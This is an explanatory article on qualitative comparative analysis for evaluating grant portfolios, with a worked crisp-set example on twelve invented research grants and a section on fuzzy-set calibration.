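# Qualitative comparative analysis of grant portfolios, and whether it can be used on AI alignment grants

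## What qualitative comparative analysis is and why evaluators use it

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a method for comparing cases to find which combinations of features go with a given result. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced it in 1987. It first became popular among political scientists who compare countries, and evaluators of aid programs and other publicly funded work adopted it later. It suits studies with more cases than one person can keep in mind but fewer than most statistical techniques need, usually between ten and fifty.

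A research funder's portfolio often falls in that range. Suppose a foundation has made thirty grants and can now see how they turned out. Some produced findings that other researchers built on, while others produced little beyond a final report. The program officers can list many features that might have mattered, such as the lead researcher's experience, whether the team worked full time and whether a second laboratory took part. No single feature separates the successes from the failures, so the funder wants to know which combinations went with success.

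A case is one unit in the comparison, here one grant. The outcome is the result to explain, such as other researchers using the project's findings. A condition is a feature of a case that may help explain the outcome, such as an experienced lead researcher. A configuration is one combination of conditions, each present or absent, such as an experienced lead and a full-time team but no second laboratory.

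QCA researchers say "condition" where a statistician would say "variable". Rubinson and Ragin (2025) explain the difference in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* with an example about age. Age is a variable, measured in years. "Elderly people" is a condition, and the researcher has to decide who belongs to that group before measuring anything. "Experienced lead researcher" is also a condition, so somebody at the foundation must decide how many finished projects make a researcher experienced, and a different answer can change the findings. Calibration is the term for the rules that turn raw information about a case into a score for a condition.

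A condition is necessary if it is present whenever the outcome occurs. For example, an experienced lead is necessary if every successful grant had one, even if some grants with experienced leads failed. A configuration is sufficient if the outcome always or nearly always follows it. An experienced lead and a full-time team are together sufficient if every grant with both succeeded, even if some grants succeeded without that combination. Analysts test for necessity by looking for what the successful grants share, and for sufficiency by checking how every grant with the configuration turned out, including the failures. A funder that studies only its successes can therefore find necessary conditions but cannot establish sufficient ones.

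### Six water projects

*Pathways to Change* (Befani 2016), a guide for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies, illustrates these ideas with six projects in Africa and India that encouraged people to report broken water points by mobile phone. The outcome is whether repairs followed.

| Project | Enough funds | Clear responsibilities | Spare parts | Repairs made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Handpumps, Kenya | yes | yes | yes | yes |
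| Maji Voice, Nairobi | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Next Drop, Bangalore | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maji Matone, Tanzania | no | no | yes | yes |
| Human Sensor Web, Zanzibar | no | yes | yes | no |
| M4W, Uganda | no | yes | no | no |

Spare parts are necessary here, because all four successful projects had them. They are not sufficient, because the Zanzibar project had them but no repairs followed. Funds, clear responsibilities and spare parts together are sufficient, because all three projects with that combination succeeded. The combination is not necessary, because repairs went ahead in Tanzania with neither enough money nor clear responsibilities.

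In this table, Zanzibar differs from the three projects that had everything only in not having enough funds. Enough funds are not necessary for repairs, as Tanzania shows, and Befani does not treat them as sufficient alone. But without them, the combination of clear responsibilities and spare parts did not work. Methodologists call such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient combination, after a 1974 account of causation by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. The factor is not enough alone, but it is an indispensable part of one of several sufficient combinations. In a grant portfolio, a full-time team would be an INUS condition if experienced leads succeeded only with such a team, while some less experienced leads succeeded by another route.

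Befani treats the finding about money as a hypothesis to test on further cases, and it needs that test. An annex to the guide gives fuller data, with six conditions for the same six projects. The Zanzibar project also lacked an available mechanic and any accountability mechanism to ensure that someone acted on the reports, so money is one of three differences between it and the three projects that had everything. All four projects that led to repairs had accountability mechanisms and the other two did not, so an analyst who had included that column in the short table could have explained all six results with one condition. Analysts choose the conditions before they apply any of the logic, and in a set this small that choice can decide the answer.

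### Three assumptions about causes

Users of QCA expect causes to behave in three ways, which Mello (2023), in *Qualitative comparative analysis*, calls causal complexity. Pattyn, Molenveld and Befani (2018), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis as an Evaluation Tool*, explain them with hypothetical examples based on a real funder's grants. Hivos, a Dutch development organization, ran two funds that paid journalists in Tanzania and Kenya to produce investigative articles and broadcasts, and it wanted to know when this work drew a response from politicians, businesses or other powerful actors.

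Conjunctural causation means that conditions work in combination. For example, an article on a subject the public cares about may provoke no response until other media pick it up. Similarly, an experienced lead may help a funded research project a lot if they give it their full attention, but very little if they give it one day a month.

Equifinality means that several combinations of conditions can lead to the same outcome. An article that deals with an urgent political matter and names the officials responsible might draw a response even if no other media cover the story. Among researchers, a veteran with a full-time team may do well, and so may a newcomer whom a strong laboratory supervises closely. Pattyn and her co-authors consider all routes to an outcome equally good explanations in principle, however often each occurs. This appeals to funders who suspect that their most unusual grant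 succeeded for different reasons than the others. But misjudging a single grant can put a false route into the findings.

Causal asymmetry means that the conditions that explain failure may differ from the opposites of those that explain success. If articles on salient subjects drew a response whenever other media repeated them, it would not follow that articles on less salient subjects, which nobody repeated, could only fail. Likewise, a funder may find that its successful grants had experienced leads and full-time teams, while its failures shared a different condition, perhaps a dataset that never arrived. Evaluators therefore analyze success and failure separately. The Hivos study had separate questions about the conditions under which the articles and broadcasts triggered a response and the conditions under which they did not.

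### How the method differs from regression

An ordinary regression estimates a coefficient for each variable, which is how much the outcome changes, on average across all the cases, when that variable changes and the others stay the same. It might show that an experienced lead raises a grant's chance of success by ten percentage points. QCA instead identifies combinations of conditions. It might show that grants with an experienced lead and a full-time team succeeded, and so did grants with a newcomer under close supervision. This result contains no average effect of experience because, on the assumptions above, the value of experience depends on what comes with it. Rubinson and Ragin write that QCA is the wrong technique for anyone who wants the separate net effect of each factor. Befani agrees that experiments and statistical models are the right methods for finding how much difference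 a program made on average.

Befani illustrates the contrast with twenty young farmers facing a fall in demand. Each could lower prices, run promotions, cut production costs, or combine these measures. Each measure on its own has almost no correlation with whether a farmer came through the crisis (−0.06 for lower prices, −0.01 for promotions and 0.10 for lower costs), and a regression on all three gives a farmer no useful guidance. The combinations are more informative. All three farmers who took every measure failed, as did both who took none, while nine of the fifteen who took some but not all succeeded.

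Befani also lists four combinations as sufficient for success, but the data give this claim less support. Seven farmers cut costs and did nothing else, and four of them failed. Five cut costs while running promotions, and two of them failed. Neither combination meets the definition of a sufficient configuration. Only the warning against doing everything or nothing holds up, and it is based on five farmers.

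Regression can also test combinations if the analyst adds an interaction term, which is an extra coefficient for cases that have several features at once. When Befani's colleague Lucie Moore added one for taking all three measures together, its coefficient was strongly negative (−1.33, with a p-value of 0.017), in line with the QCA result. Befani defends QCA on the grounds that it had already shown which term was worth adding, and that a model with all the possible interactions was much harder to read. This is a fair practical point, and it matters more as the number of conditions grows. Eight yes-or-no conditions allow 247 interaction terms, far more than a regression on fifty grants could handle. QCA also runs short of cases, however, because the same eight conditions produce 256 possible configurations and fifty grants can fill at most fifty of them.

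Seawright (2005), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis vis-à-vis Regression*, examined the claim that QCA requires fewer restrictive assumptions than regression and objected that its advocates had not adequately considered the causal assumptions behind their own method. He judged methods by how many assumptions that are impossible or hard to check a reader must accept before believing the findings. In the water projects, for example, a reader who believes that money made the difference in Zanzibar must accept that nothing outside the three columns mattered.

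### From Ragin's book to aid evaluation

Ragin set out the method in *The Comparative Method* (1987). He had trained as a quantitative social scientist, and in the *Introduction to the 2014 Edition* (2014) he traces the book to methodological problems he ran into during the 1970s and 1980s. He wanted to formalize what researchers do when they compare a few cases closely. The analyst lists the combinations of conditions in a truth table, then merges rows to drop conditions that make no difference, a procedure similar to simplifying electrical switching circuits.

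The 1987 version worked only with crisp sets, to which a case either belongs (1) or does not (0), so a grant is either in the set of successful grants or out of it. Ragin's *Fuzzy-Set Social Science* (2000) added fuzzy sets, to which a case can belong to any degree from 0 to 1. The Hivos evaluators used fuzzy sets to score the response to a piece of journalism. A piece was fully in the set if a powerful actor explained itself and took action on the underlying problem, more in than out if the actor took only symbolic action, more out than in if the actor offered an explanation but did nothing, and fully out if nobody responded. Rubinson and Ragin now treat a crisp set as a fuzzy set with two values, and advise against forcing a yes or no on anything that comes in degrees.

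Evaluators were slow to adopt the method. Befani learned of it from a two-page memo in 2003, while working on a doctorate in Brussels. The next year, as an intern in the World Bank's evaluation department, she used it to synthesize some of the Bank's evaluations and presented the findings at a lunchtime talk. She calls this a one-off with no follow-up. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Garcia, 2016), a slide presentation from the Global Environment Facility's evaluation office, dates the first use in evaluation to a 2007 article by Befani, Simone Ledermann and Fritz Sager, three years after the World Bank exercise.

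Aid evaluators became interested in QCA in the 2010s. For about a decade, efforts to make their field more rigorous had mostly relied on randomized trials and designs that imitate them. In 2012 Elliot Stern and colleagues, including Befani, wrote a working paper for Britain's Department for International Development on broadening the methods for impact evaluation, and it gave QCA a prominent place. Befani's guide followed in 2016, but Pattyn, Molenveld and Befani still described applications in evaluation as rather scarce. The World Bank's evaluators eventually returned to the method in the Independent Evaluation Group's *Using Qualitative Comparative Analysis to Explore Causal Links*, which applies it to renewable energy investments alongside a literature review and a review of 546 projects.

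Evaluators use QCA partly because it works with few cases, though estimates of the minimum range from three (Befani) to twelve or fifteen (Mello). The bigger reason is that aid projects seldom produce results on their own. A project may supply spare parts to a district where nobody has money for repairs, or to one where the local authority would have found the parts anyway. An official deciding where to send parts next would learn little from an average over both districts.

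Evaluators can use QCA to find out under what conditions a program works, as they did for a training program in Belgium. The Flemish agency for the European Social Fund paid for courses in skills such as leadership. According to Pattyn's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, a chapter for policy evaluators, earlier studies had found that the subsidies had a positive effect, but employees did not always use at work what they had learned. So the agency asked under what conditions the training worked. The evaluators compared fifty cases, fifteen of them successes, on eight conditions that included support from a supervisor, autonomy and a balanced workload. No single condition was necessary for success. Eight combinations of conditions were sufficient, but with only fifteen successes there is little evidence for each combination.

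Pattyn also warns that QCA finds only associations and leaves the causal interpretation to the evaluator. Rubinson and Ragin agree that the technique is descriptive, and say causal inference is possible only at the level of the individual case. The Flemish evaluators therefore used the QCA results to choose a few cases for process tracing, a step-by-step reconstruction of how a cause led to its effect. They returned to those cases to learn how the training had changed what people did at work.

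## A crisp-set analysis of twelve grants, step by step

In this invented example, a foundation has closed twelve research grants and counts a grant as a success if other researchers went on to use its findings. The program officers think three conditions may have mattered. E is an experienced lead researcher, meaning someone who had already led two finished projects. M is regular feedback from a group that would use the work, and F is funding for a year or more. Each grant scores 1 for each condition it has and 0 for each it lacks.

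| Grant | E | M | F | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Eight grants succeeded and four failed. In QCA formulas, a capital letter means that a condition is present and a lowercase letter means that it is absent. An asterisk means "and" and a plus sign means "or". Grant 4 is written `E*M*f` because it had an experienced lead and regular feedback but less than a year of funding.

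### The truth table

Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and each combination gets a row in the truth table. The analyst sorts the grants into the rows and works out each row's consistency, the share of its grants that succeeded.

| Configuration | Grants | Successes | Consistency | Code for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `E*M*F` | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| `E*M*f` | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
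| `E*m*F` | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| `E*m*f` | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| `e*M*F` | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| `e*m*F` | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| `e*M*f` | 0 | none | none | ? |
| `e*m*f` | 0 | none | none | ? |

The last column depends on a threshold. Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, gives the example of a researcher who codes a row 1 if its consistency is at least 0.80 and 0 otherwise. He regards scores under 0.70 as substantially inconsistent. For crisp sets, consistency is the proportion of a row's cases that have the outcome, while fuzzy sets need a weighted formula.

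At a threshold of 0.8, a row with four or fewer grants passes only if every grant succeeded, because one failure in four lowers the score to 0.75. A row needs at least five grants to pass with one failure, and no row in this portfolio of twelve has that many.

Larger datasets leave more room for choice in setting the threshold. Ragin shows this with about 4,200 respondents to an American survey, whom he sorted by race, gender and class background to see which groups avoided poverty. With a threshold of 0.80, the formula is "white and advantaged". At 0.745 it becomes "white or advantaged", which covers far more people. He recommends lowering the threshold one row at a time and reporting how the formula changes, though he thinks this helps less when there are few cases. It would show little for the twelve grants, because no scores fall between 1.00 and 0.50 and any threshold between them gives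 the same table.

Analysts may also set a minimum number of cases per row. Befani shows the effect on an evaluation of aid that donors paid into the budgets of fourteen African governments, where the outcome was a rise in girls' primary school enrollment. A minimum of two cases per row reduces her truth table from nine rows with cases to four. If the foundation applied the same rule, `e*m*F` would drop out of the table and the failure of grant 12 would not affect the result.

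### The contradictory row

Grants 10 and 11 both had a newcomer in charge, regular feedback and a full year of funding, yet one succeeded and the other failed. The three conditions cannot explain the difference, which makes `e*M*F` a contradictory row.

Analysts can look for a further condition that separates the cases. In Befani's budget-support data, Niger and Zambia both had indicators on gender in the main planning document and no working group on gender, but enrollment rose only in Niger. Adding free primary education as a condition separated them, while adding the level of aid did not, since both received a lot. However, Zambia was the country with free schooling, and most people would expect free schooling to raise enrollment. Any two grants differ in something, and that difference may not explain their results. A fourth condition would also double the foundation's truth table to sixteen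 rows for twelve grants.

A contradiction can also come from calibration. Befani describes an evaluation of protected nature areas in which illegal activity declined in 27 of the 28 areas where staff gave information to local communities. In the one exception, staff had informed a single community and perhaps missed the people responsible. Nobody checked how widely staff had spread information in the other areas. Befani suggests that the evaluators could have done this and, if every successful area had informed more than one community, raised the threshold for counting information as provided.

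The foundation could similarly change its definition of experience. Suppose that the lead on grant 10 had finished one earlier project and none of the other newcomers had finished any. If the officers lowered their bar from two projects to one, grant 10 would move to the top row, the contradiction would disappear, and every success would have an experienced lead. The officers should make this change only if they would have defined experience that way without knowing how grant 10 turned out. In what follows, they keep the original definition, and the row is still coded 0.

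### Merging rows

Boolean minimization merges any two rows coded 1 that differ in exactly one condition. The merged row omits that condition because the outcome is the same whether it is present or absent. *The Logical Minimization*, a chapter of an online book on the R package QCA, gives the rule as `A*B + A*b = A`. The engineer Edward McCluskey published the procedure in 1956, building on earlier work by the logician W. V. Quine.

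The foundation has three rows to work with:

- `E*M*F` and `E*M*f` differ only in the length of funding, so they merge into `E*M`.
- `E*M*F` and `E*m*F` differ only in feedback, so they merge into `E*F`.
- `E*M*f` and `E*m*F` differ in two conditions and cannot merge.

Neither `E*M` nor `E*F` can be simplified further this way, so both are prime implicants. The analyst then checks which of them the solution needs, using a chart of the rows each one accounts for.

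| | `E*M*F` | `E*M*f` | `E*m*F` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `E*M` | x | x | |
| `E*F` | x | | x |

Only `E*M` accounts for the short grants with feedback, and only `E*F` accounts for the year-long grants without it. The solution needs both:

`E*M + E*F → success`

Grants succeeded if they had an experienced lead and either regular feedback or at least a year of funding. Two grants had an experienced lead but neither of the other two conditions, and both failed.

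The failed grants affected this calculation only by keeping their rows out of it. If the officers had accepted a consistency of 0.5, the contradictory row would have counted as a success and `M*F` would have joined the formula, a change that depends on one newcomer's grant. The advice would then have been that any two of the three conditions are enough, which is true of eight of the nine grants the rule covers.

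### Consistency and coverage of the result

The analyst next checks the formula against the grants. All five grants with an experienced lead and feedback succeeded, as did all five with an experienced lead and at least a year of funding. Grants 1, 2 and 3 are in both groups, so the formula covers 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 grants.

| | Grants | Successes | Consistency | Raw coverage | Unique coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
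| `E*M` | 5 | 5 | 5/5 | 5/8 | 2/8 |
| `E*F` | 5 | 5 | 5/5 | 5/8 | 2/8 |
| Whole solution | 7 | 7 | 7/7 | 7/8 | |

Coverage is the share of the eight successes that the solution accounts for. A path's raw coverage counts every success on it, including those that another path also explains. Its unique coverage counts only the successes that the solution would lose without that path, which are grants 4 and 5 for `E*M` and grants 6 and 7 for `E*F`. The whole solution misses only grant 10, the newcomer from the contradictory row.

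The claim that there are two separate routes to success depends on two grants for each route, so a consistency of 7/7 is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Checking whether chance alone could produce such a pattern requires a separate calculation.

### Is experience necessary?

Experience appears in both paths, but one of the eight successes had no experienced lead. Experience therefore has a necessity score of 7/8, or 0.875, just short of the usual threshold of 0.9. Befani says near-necessity starts to mean something at 85 or 90 percent, "if not higher", so a lenient analyst might still count experience as nearly necessary. With only eight successes, a single exception lowers the score by 0.125, so a threshold of 0.9 allows no exceptions. Feedback and longer funding each score 6/8, or 0.75.

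When no single condition is necessary, Befani suggests looking at alternatives joined by "or". Every successful grant had feedback or at least a year of money, so `M + F` scores 8/8. But the more alternatives the analyst joins, the easier the test is to pass. `E + F` also scores 8/8, because all twelve grants had one or the other. Methodologists call a necessary condition trivial if it is present whether or not the outcome occurs. To detect this, analysts also compute a coverage score for necessity, which is the success rate among grants that have the condition. For `E + F` it is 8/12, the success rate of the whole portfolio. `M + F` does better at 8/10, because the two grants with neither both failed.

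### Two kinds of grant that nobody made

The truth table has two logical remainders, `e*M*f` and `e*m*f`. The foundation never gave a newcomer a short grant, with or without feedback.

Glaesser (2022), in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, lists reasons why some configurations don't appear in the data. The sample may be too small, the combination may be logically impossible, or one condition may always come with another. For example, the foundation might have had a rule that every newcomer gets a full year, so more grants under the same rule would never produce the missing configuration. Even large samples can have this problem. *The Logical Minimization* cites a study by Stephanie Thompson that found limited diversity among 17,000 people born in Britain in 1970.

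Glaesser explains the consequences with an example from Ragin. Six countries with strong unions and strong left-wing parties have generous welfare states. Thirteen countries without strong left-wing parties do not, though eight of them have strong unions. No country has strong left-wing parties and weak unions, so the data cannot show whether strong left-wing parties are enough on their own or also need strong unions. The answer depends on what the analyst assumes would happen in a country with that missing combination.

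QCA has three standard ways of handling remainders, and each produces its own solution. The conservative solution uses only the rows coded 1. For the foundation, it is the formula already found, `E*M + E*F`. Methodologists disagree about whether this solution avoids assumptions. According to *The Logical Minimization*, it makes none about the remainders, hence its use of the name "conservative" instead of the older "complex". Glaesser, like Ragin, holds that it in effect treats every missing configuration as a failure. The difference hardly matters to a funder who only wants to describe twelve past grants. But a funder who used the formula to screen new applications would reject every newcomer who asked for a short grant, and so would be acting on Glaesser's reading.

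The parsimonious solution lets the algorithm count a remainder as a success wherever that shortens the formula. The configuration `e*m*f` doesn't help. Two of the three rows that differ from it in one condition contain only failures, and the third is the other remainder, `e*M*f`. Merging the two remainders gives `e*f`, which describes no grant that the foundation made. The configuration `e*M*f` is more useful, because it differs from the successful `E*M*f` only in experience. If short grants to newcomers with feedback would also succeed, the two rows merge into `M*f`, which adds a line to the chart.

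| | `E*M*F` | `E*M*f` | `E*m*F` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `E*M` | x | x | |
| `E*F` | x | | x |
| `M*f` | | x | |

`E*F` has to stay, because nothing else accounts for `E*m*F`. That leaves `E*M*f`, and either `E*M` or `M*f` can account for it. So the search ends with two models of equal length:

- `E*F + E*M → success`
- `E*F + M*f → success`

### Choosing between equally short models

Methodologists call this model ambiguity. Both formulas have a consistency of 7/7 and a coverage of 7/8, and they cover the same seven grants, so no statistic computed from these grants can distinguish between them.

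They would still lead the foundation to different decisions. `E*F + E*M` is the conservative solution again and needs no assumption about unseen grants. `E*F + M*f` includes short funding in a recipe for success and implies that a newcomer with feedback and six months of money would do well. But only one of the two newcomers who had feedback and a full year of funding succeeded, and nobody at the foundation is likely to believe that a shorter grant would have helped them.

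Ambiguity also occurs in real data. A worked example in *The Logical Minimization* uses five conditions to explain the survival of democracy in eighteen European countries. At a threshold of 0.8, the parsimonious search finds one model. At 0.5, it finds five, all equally short. Researchers may miss longer alternatives, because by default the software shows only the shortest formulas. In a small dataset from *QCA extensions*, a later chapter of the same book, a two-term formula and a three-term formula both fit perfectly, but the longer one appears only if the user asks for every possible solution. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, Cooper and Glaesser (2015) reanalyze Olav Stokke's dataset of ten attempts to shame states into better fishing practices. They point out a second, longer parsimonious model that the standard software leaves out and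 that the earlier literature on the case did not discuss.

The two models for the foundation differ in one prediction, which one new grant could test. If the foundation gave a newcomer with a feedback group six months of funding and the project failed, `M*f` would be inconsistent and only `E*F + E*M` would remain. If the project succeeded, `M*f` would enter even the conservative solution. A single grant is weak evidence either way, but a funder can at least create the missing case, unlike a historian studying past democracies.

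### Directional expectations and the intermediate solution

The intermediate solution admits only remainders that agree with the analyst's directional expectations, which are prior judgments about whether the presence or absence of each condition should contribute to the outcome. *The Logical Minimization* uses city fires as an example. Anyone who studies their causes expects air to contribute, so a formula that depends on fires occurring without air is not credible, however short it is.

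Suppose the officers expect all three conditions to help. `E*M*f` succeeded, but the remainder `e*M*f` lacks the experienced lead, so they have no reason to think it would succeed too. Methodologists call such a remainder a difficult counterfactual. An easy counterfactual adds a helpful condition to a combination that already works. Neither of the foundation's remainders is an easy counterfactual for success, so the algorithm may not use either, and the intermediate solution is the same as the conservative one, `E*M + E*F`.

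The expectations can exclude many counterfactuals in larger tables. In the example about democracy, five conditions produce 32 configurations, and 23 of them have no country. The parsimonious solution relies on 12 of these remainders. When the analyst expects every condition to favor democracy, only one of the 12 counts as an easy counterfactual.

Glaesser objects that a directional expectation applies to a condition regardless of the other conditions, while QCA assumes that a condition's effect depends on them. The officers expect experience to help everywhere. But on a six-month grant with an active user group, a newcomer might follow the group's advice more closely than a veteran with fixed ideas. If the officers thought this likely, they would have to drop their expectation about experience, which would make `e*M*f` admissible again and bring back the ambiguity.

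Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann proposed a further filter: if a condition is necessary for the outcome, remainders that lack it may not count as successes. In every successful case in Stokke's fishing data, the critics could cite the advice of the fishing regime's own scientists. The parsimonious solution omits this condition because 10 of the 16 remainders it treats as successes lack such advice. Under Schneider and Wagemann's rule, whether `e*M*f` may count as a success depends on the foundation's score of 7/8 for experience. If grant 10 had failed, experience would be necessary and the rule would exclude `e*M*f`.

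Cooper and Glaesser doubt that the rule is safe. In Stokke's data, every failure involved a change of behavior that was inconvenient for the target. By the same reasoning, a convenient change should be enough for success, and a lack of scientific advice should be enough for failure. A case with both features would have to both succeed and fail. The rule therefore implies that no such case can exist, but ten cases are a poor basis for that conclusion.

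Befani advises starting with the conservative solution. If it is too complicated to interpret, she recommends choosing a few helpful remainders by hand and justifying each one. With more than five or six conditions, she finds the parsimonious solution almost always uninformative. Michael Baumgartner, who developed a related method called coincidence analysis, disagrees. As Glaesser reports, he argues that only parsimonious models reliably identify the conditions that make a difference, and that a suitable algorithm can find them without any assumptions about remainders. Simulations in which the researcher knows the true cause are more direct evidence on this dispute than any argument about a single portfolio.

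How the analyst treats the contradictory row also affects the parsimonious solution. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm can merge all four configurations that include feedback, three observed and one unseen, and the result is `M + E*F`. Feedback then appears sufficient on its own, although one of the seven grants that had it failed. The foundation's lesson would change from "find experienced people" to "set up user groups" because the analyst counted the contradictory row as a success and assumed that a kind of grant the foundation never made would succeed.

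### Explaining the failures separately

To analyze failure, the officers return to the truth table and compute the share of grants in each row that failed. Both grants in `E*m*f` failed, and so did the one grant in `e*m*F`. The contradictory row scores 0.5 again, so it misses the threshold for failure as well as the one for success. The rows coded 1 for failure are therefore not simply the rows coded 0 for success, and *The Logical Minimization* warns against confusing the two. When it leaves one condition out of the data on democracy and requires perfect consistency, two rows that together contain eight of the eighteen countries qualify for neither survival nor breakdown.

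`E*m*f` and `e*m*F` differ in two conditions, so the conservative solution cannot shorten them:

`E*m*f + e*m*F → failure`

The remainder `e*m*f` now becomes useful. It differs in one condition from each of the two failing rows, and if the officers assume that it would fail, they obtain the parsimonious solution:

`m*f + e*m → failure`

Grants failed if they had no regular feedback and either a small budget or an inexperienced lead. This formula accounts for three of the four failures, all except grant 11 in the contradictory row. It assumes only that a newcomer with little money and no feedback would fail, which anyone who expects the three conditions to help will accept. That remainder is therefore an easy counterfactual for failure, so the intermediate solution is the same as the parsimonious one. In Befani's budget-support evaluation, too, an easy counterfactual was available to simplify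 the explanation of failure but not of success.

The officers should also check that they have not counted the same remainder as both a success and a failure. They have not, because the success formula they kept uses no remainders. In the data on democracy, the analyst counted 12 remainders as survivals in the parsimonious search, and 8 of those also counted as breakdowns in the search for the opposite outcome.

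It might seem quicker to derive the failure formula by logic. De Morgan's law, a rule for negating statements that contain "and" and "or", turns `E*M + E*F` into its opposite:

`e + m*f`

As an explanation of failure, this means a grant fails if its lead is a newcomer, or if it has neither feedback nor a year of money. It covers all four failures but also grant 10, which succeeded. Compared with `m*f + e*m`, it adds every newcomer who had feedback, which means the contradictory row, where one of two grants succeeded, and the unseen configuration `e*M*f`. The logical mirror counts as failure everything the success formula does not explain, so it treats a lack of evidence about newcomers as evidence against them. A foundation that relied on the mirror would stop funding newcomers. The separate analysis gives the foundation a reason to look at feedback first, since three of the four failures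 had none.

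## Fuzzy sets and the scoring of research success

The crisp-set analysis counted a grant as a success if other researchers later used its findings. Under that rule, a dataset that one laboratory borrowed once scores the same as a method that forty groups adopted. Raising the threshold to three uses would still score the method with forty users the same as one with three, and it would also score a finding with two users the same as one with none.

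A fuzzy set keeps more of this information because it allows partial membership. A score of 0.8 in the set of widely used research means the grant is mostly, but not fully, in the set. In *Fuzzy Sets*, an essay on calibration, Ragin warns against reading such scores as probabilities. The statement "beer is a deadly poison" might have a truth value of 0.05 because it is almost entirely false. People drink beer without worrying, but nobody would drink a liquid with a 0.05 probability of being a deadly poison. Likewise, a grant with a score of 0.7 does not have a 70 percent chance of having succeeded. The foundation already knows what happened, and the score describes how well "widely used" fits the research.

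A case that scores 0.5, the crossover point, is as much out of the set as in it. Ragin treats this as the point of greatest ambiguity. Rutten (2025), in *A Handout for Getting Calibration Right*, argues that no case can really be at this point, since a case either has enough of the relevant characteristics to count as an example or does not. Evaluators also have a practical reason to avoid the score, because a grant that scores 0.5 on any condition cannot be assigned to a row of the truth table.

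### From a count to a score

Ragin's direct method turns a numerical measure into fuzzy scores using three anchors that the analyst chooses: the values at which a case is fully out of the set, at the crossover and fully in. Suppose the foundation counts independent uses of each result, meaning projects by other teams that build on it. For the set of widely used research, the officers decide that a result is fully out with no uses, at the crossover with three and fully in with ten.

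The method works through log-odds. The odds of a score are the score divided by one minus the score, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Ragin gives the upper anchor log-odds of 3 and the lower anchor −3, which correspond to scores of about 0.95 and 0.05. Every other count falls on a straight line between the crossover and the anchor on its side:

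- Above the crossover: `log-odds = 3 × (uses − 3) / (10 − 3)`
- Below the crossover: `log-odds = 3 × (uses − 3) / (3 − 0)`

The last step turns the log-odds back into a score, which always stays between 0 and 1:

`score = exp(log-odds) / (1 + exp(log-odds))`

For five uses, the log-odds are 3 × 2/7, or about 0.86, and the score is 0.70. For one use, the log-odds are −2 and the score is 0.12.

| Independent uses | Log-odds | Score |
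|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 15.86 | 1.00 |

The thirty uses between the last two rows add only 0.05, while the two uses between three and five add 0.20. This is deliberate, because a difference in the raw numbers can be irrelevant to the concept. Ragin's example is the age of states. A scholar of early and late state formation would call a 500-year-old state and a 250-year-old state both fully early.

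The anchors depend on the name of the set. Ragin scores countries by national income per person. For the set of developed countries, he uses anchors of $2,500, $5,000 and $20,000, and Turkey, at $2,980, scores 0.08. For the set of countries that are "at least moderately developed", he uses $1,000, $2,500 and $7,500, and Turkey scores 0.57 with the same income. A foundation would need lower anchors for "research that somebody used" than for "widely used research".

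A crossover of exactly three uses has a drawback, because some grants will have three uses and score 0.5. Rutten recommends a crossover that no case can have. With a crossover of 2.5, a grant with three uses scores 0.55 and counts as more in the set than out. With 3.5, it scores 0.39 and counts as more out than in. The officers have to decide which side a grant with three uses belongs on, and simulations can show how much such decisions change the findings.

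In the direct method of calibrating fuzzy sets, the analyst chooses all three anchors and the software does the arithmetic. TASO's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, a briefing for evaluators in higher education, therefore gives a mistaken reason for presenting crisp sets as more transparent, which is that software sets the thresholds in the fuzzy version.

### Combining scores and testing sufficiency

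Fuzzy sets use the same operations as crisp sets, with three rules for scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a grant scores 0.8 for an experienced lead (`E`) and 0.3 for regular feedback (`M`).

- AND takes the lower score, so `E*M` is 0.3.
- OR takes the higher score, so `E + M` is 0.8.
- NOT subtracts the score from 1, so `m`, the absence of regular feedback, is 0.7.

The rule for AND means that strength in one condition cannot make up for weakness in another. If the lead's score rose from 0.8 to 1, `E*M` would still be 0.3.

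Sets defined with NOT need careful labeling. Ragin points out that someone with a middle income may score low in both the set of high-income people and the set of low-income people, so "not high" does not mean "low". Similarly, a grant that scores 0.3 in the set of widely used research scores 0.7 in the set of research that is not widely used, but it may still have produced a careful result that one or two groups rely on. A funder that wants to explain projects that came to nothing needs a separate set for them, with its own anchors.

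A configuration is sufficient in fuzzy terms if each case's score in it is no higher than its score in the outcome. With x as the score in the configuration and y as the score in the outcome, the fuzzy formulas for consistency and coverage are:

- `consistency = sum of min(x, y) / sum of x`
- `coverage = sum of min(x, y) / sum of y`

| Grant | Configuration (x) | Success (y) | min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
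| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Consistency is 2.3/2.5 = 0.92, and coverage is 2.3/2.6 = 0.88. Grants B and D lower the consistency because each scores 0.1 higher on the configuration than on success. Grants A and C lower the coverage because they score higher on success than on the configuration. When all the scores are 0 or 1, the formulas give the simple shares used for the twelve grants.

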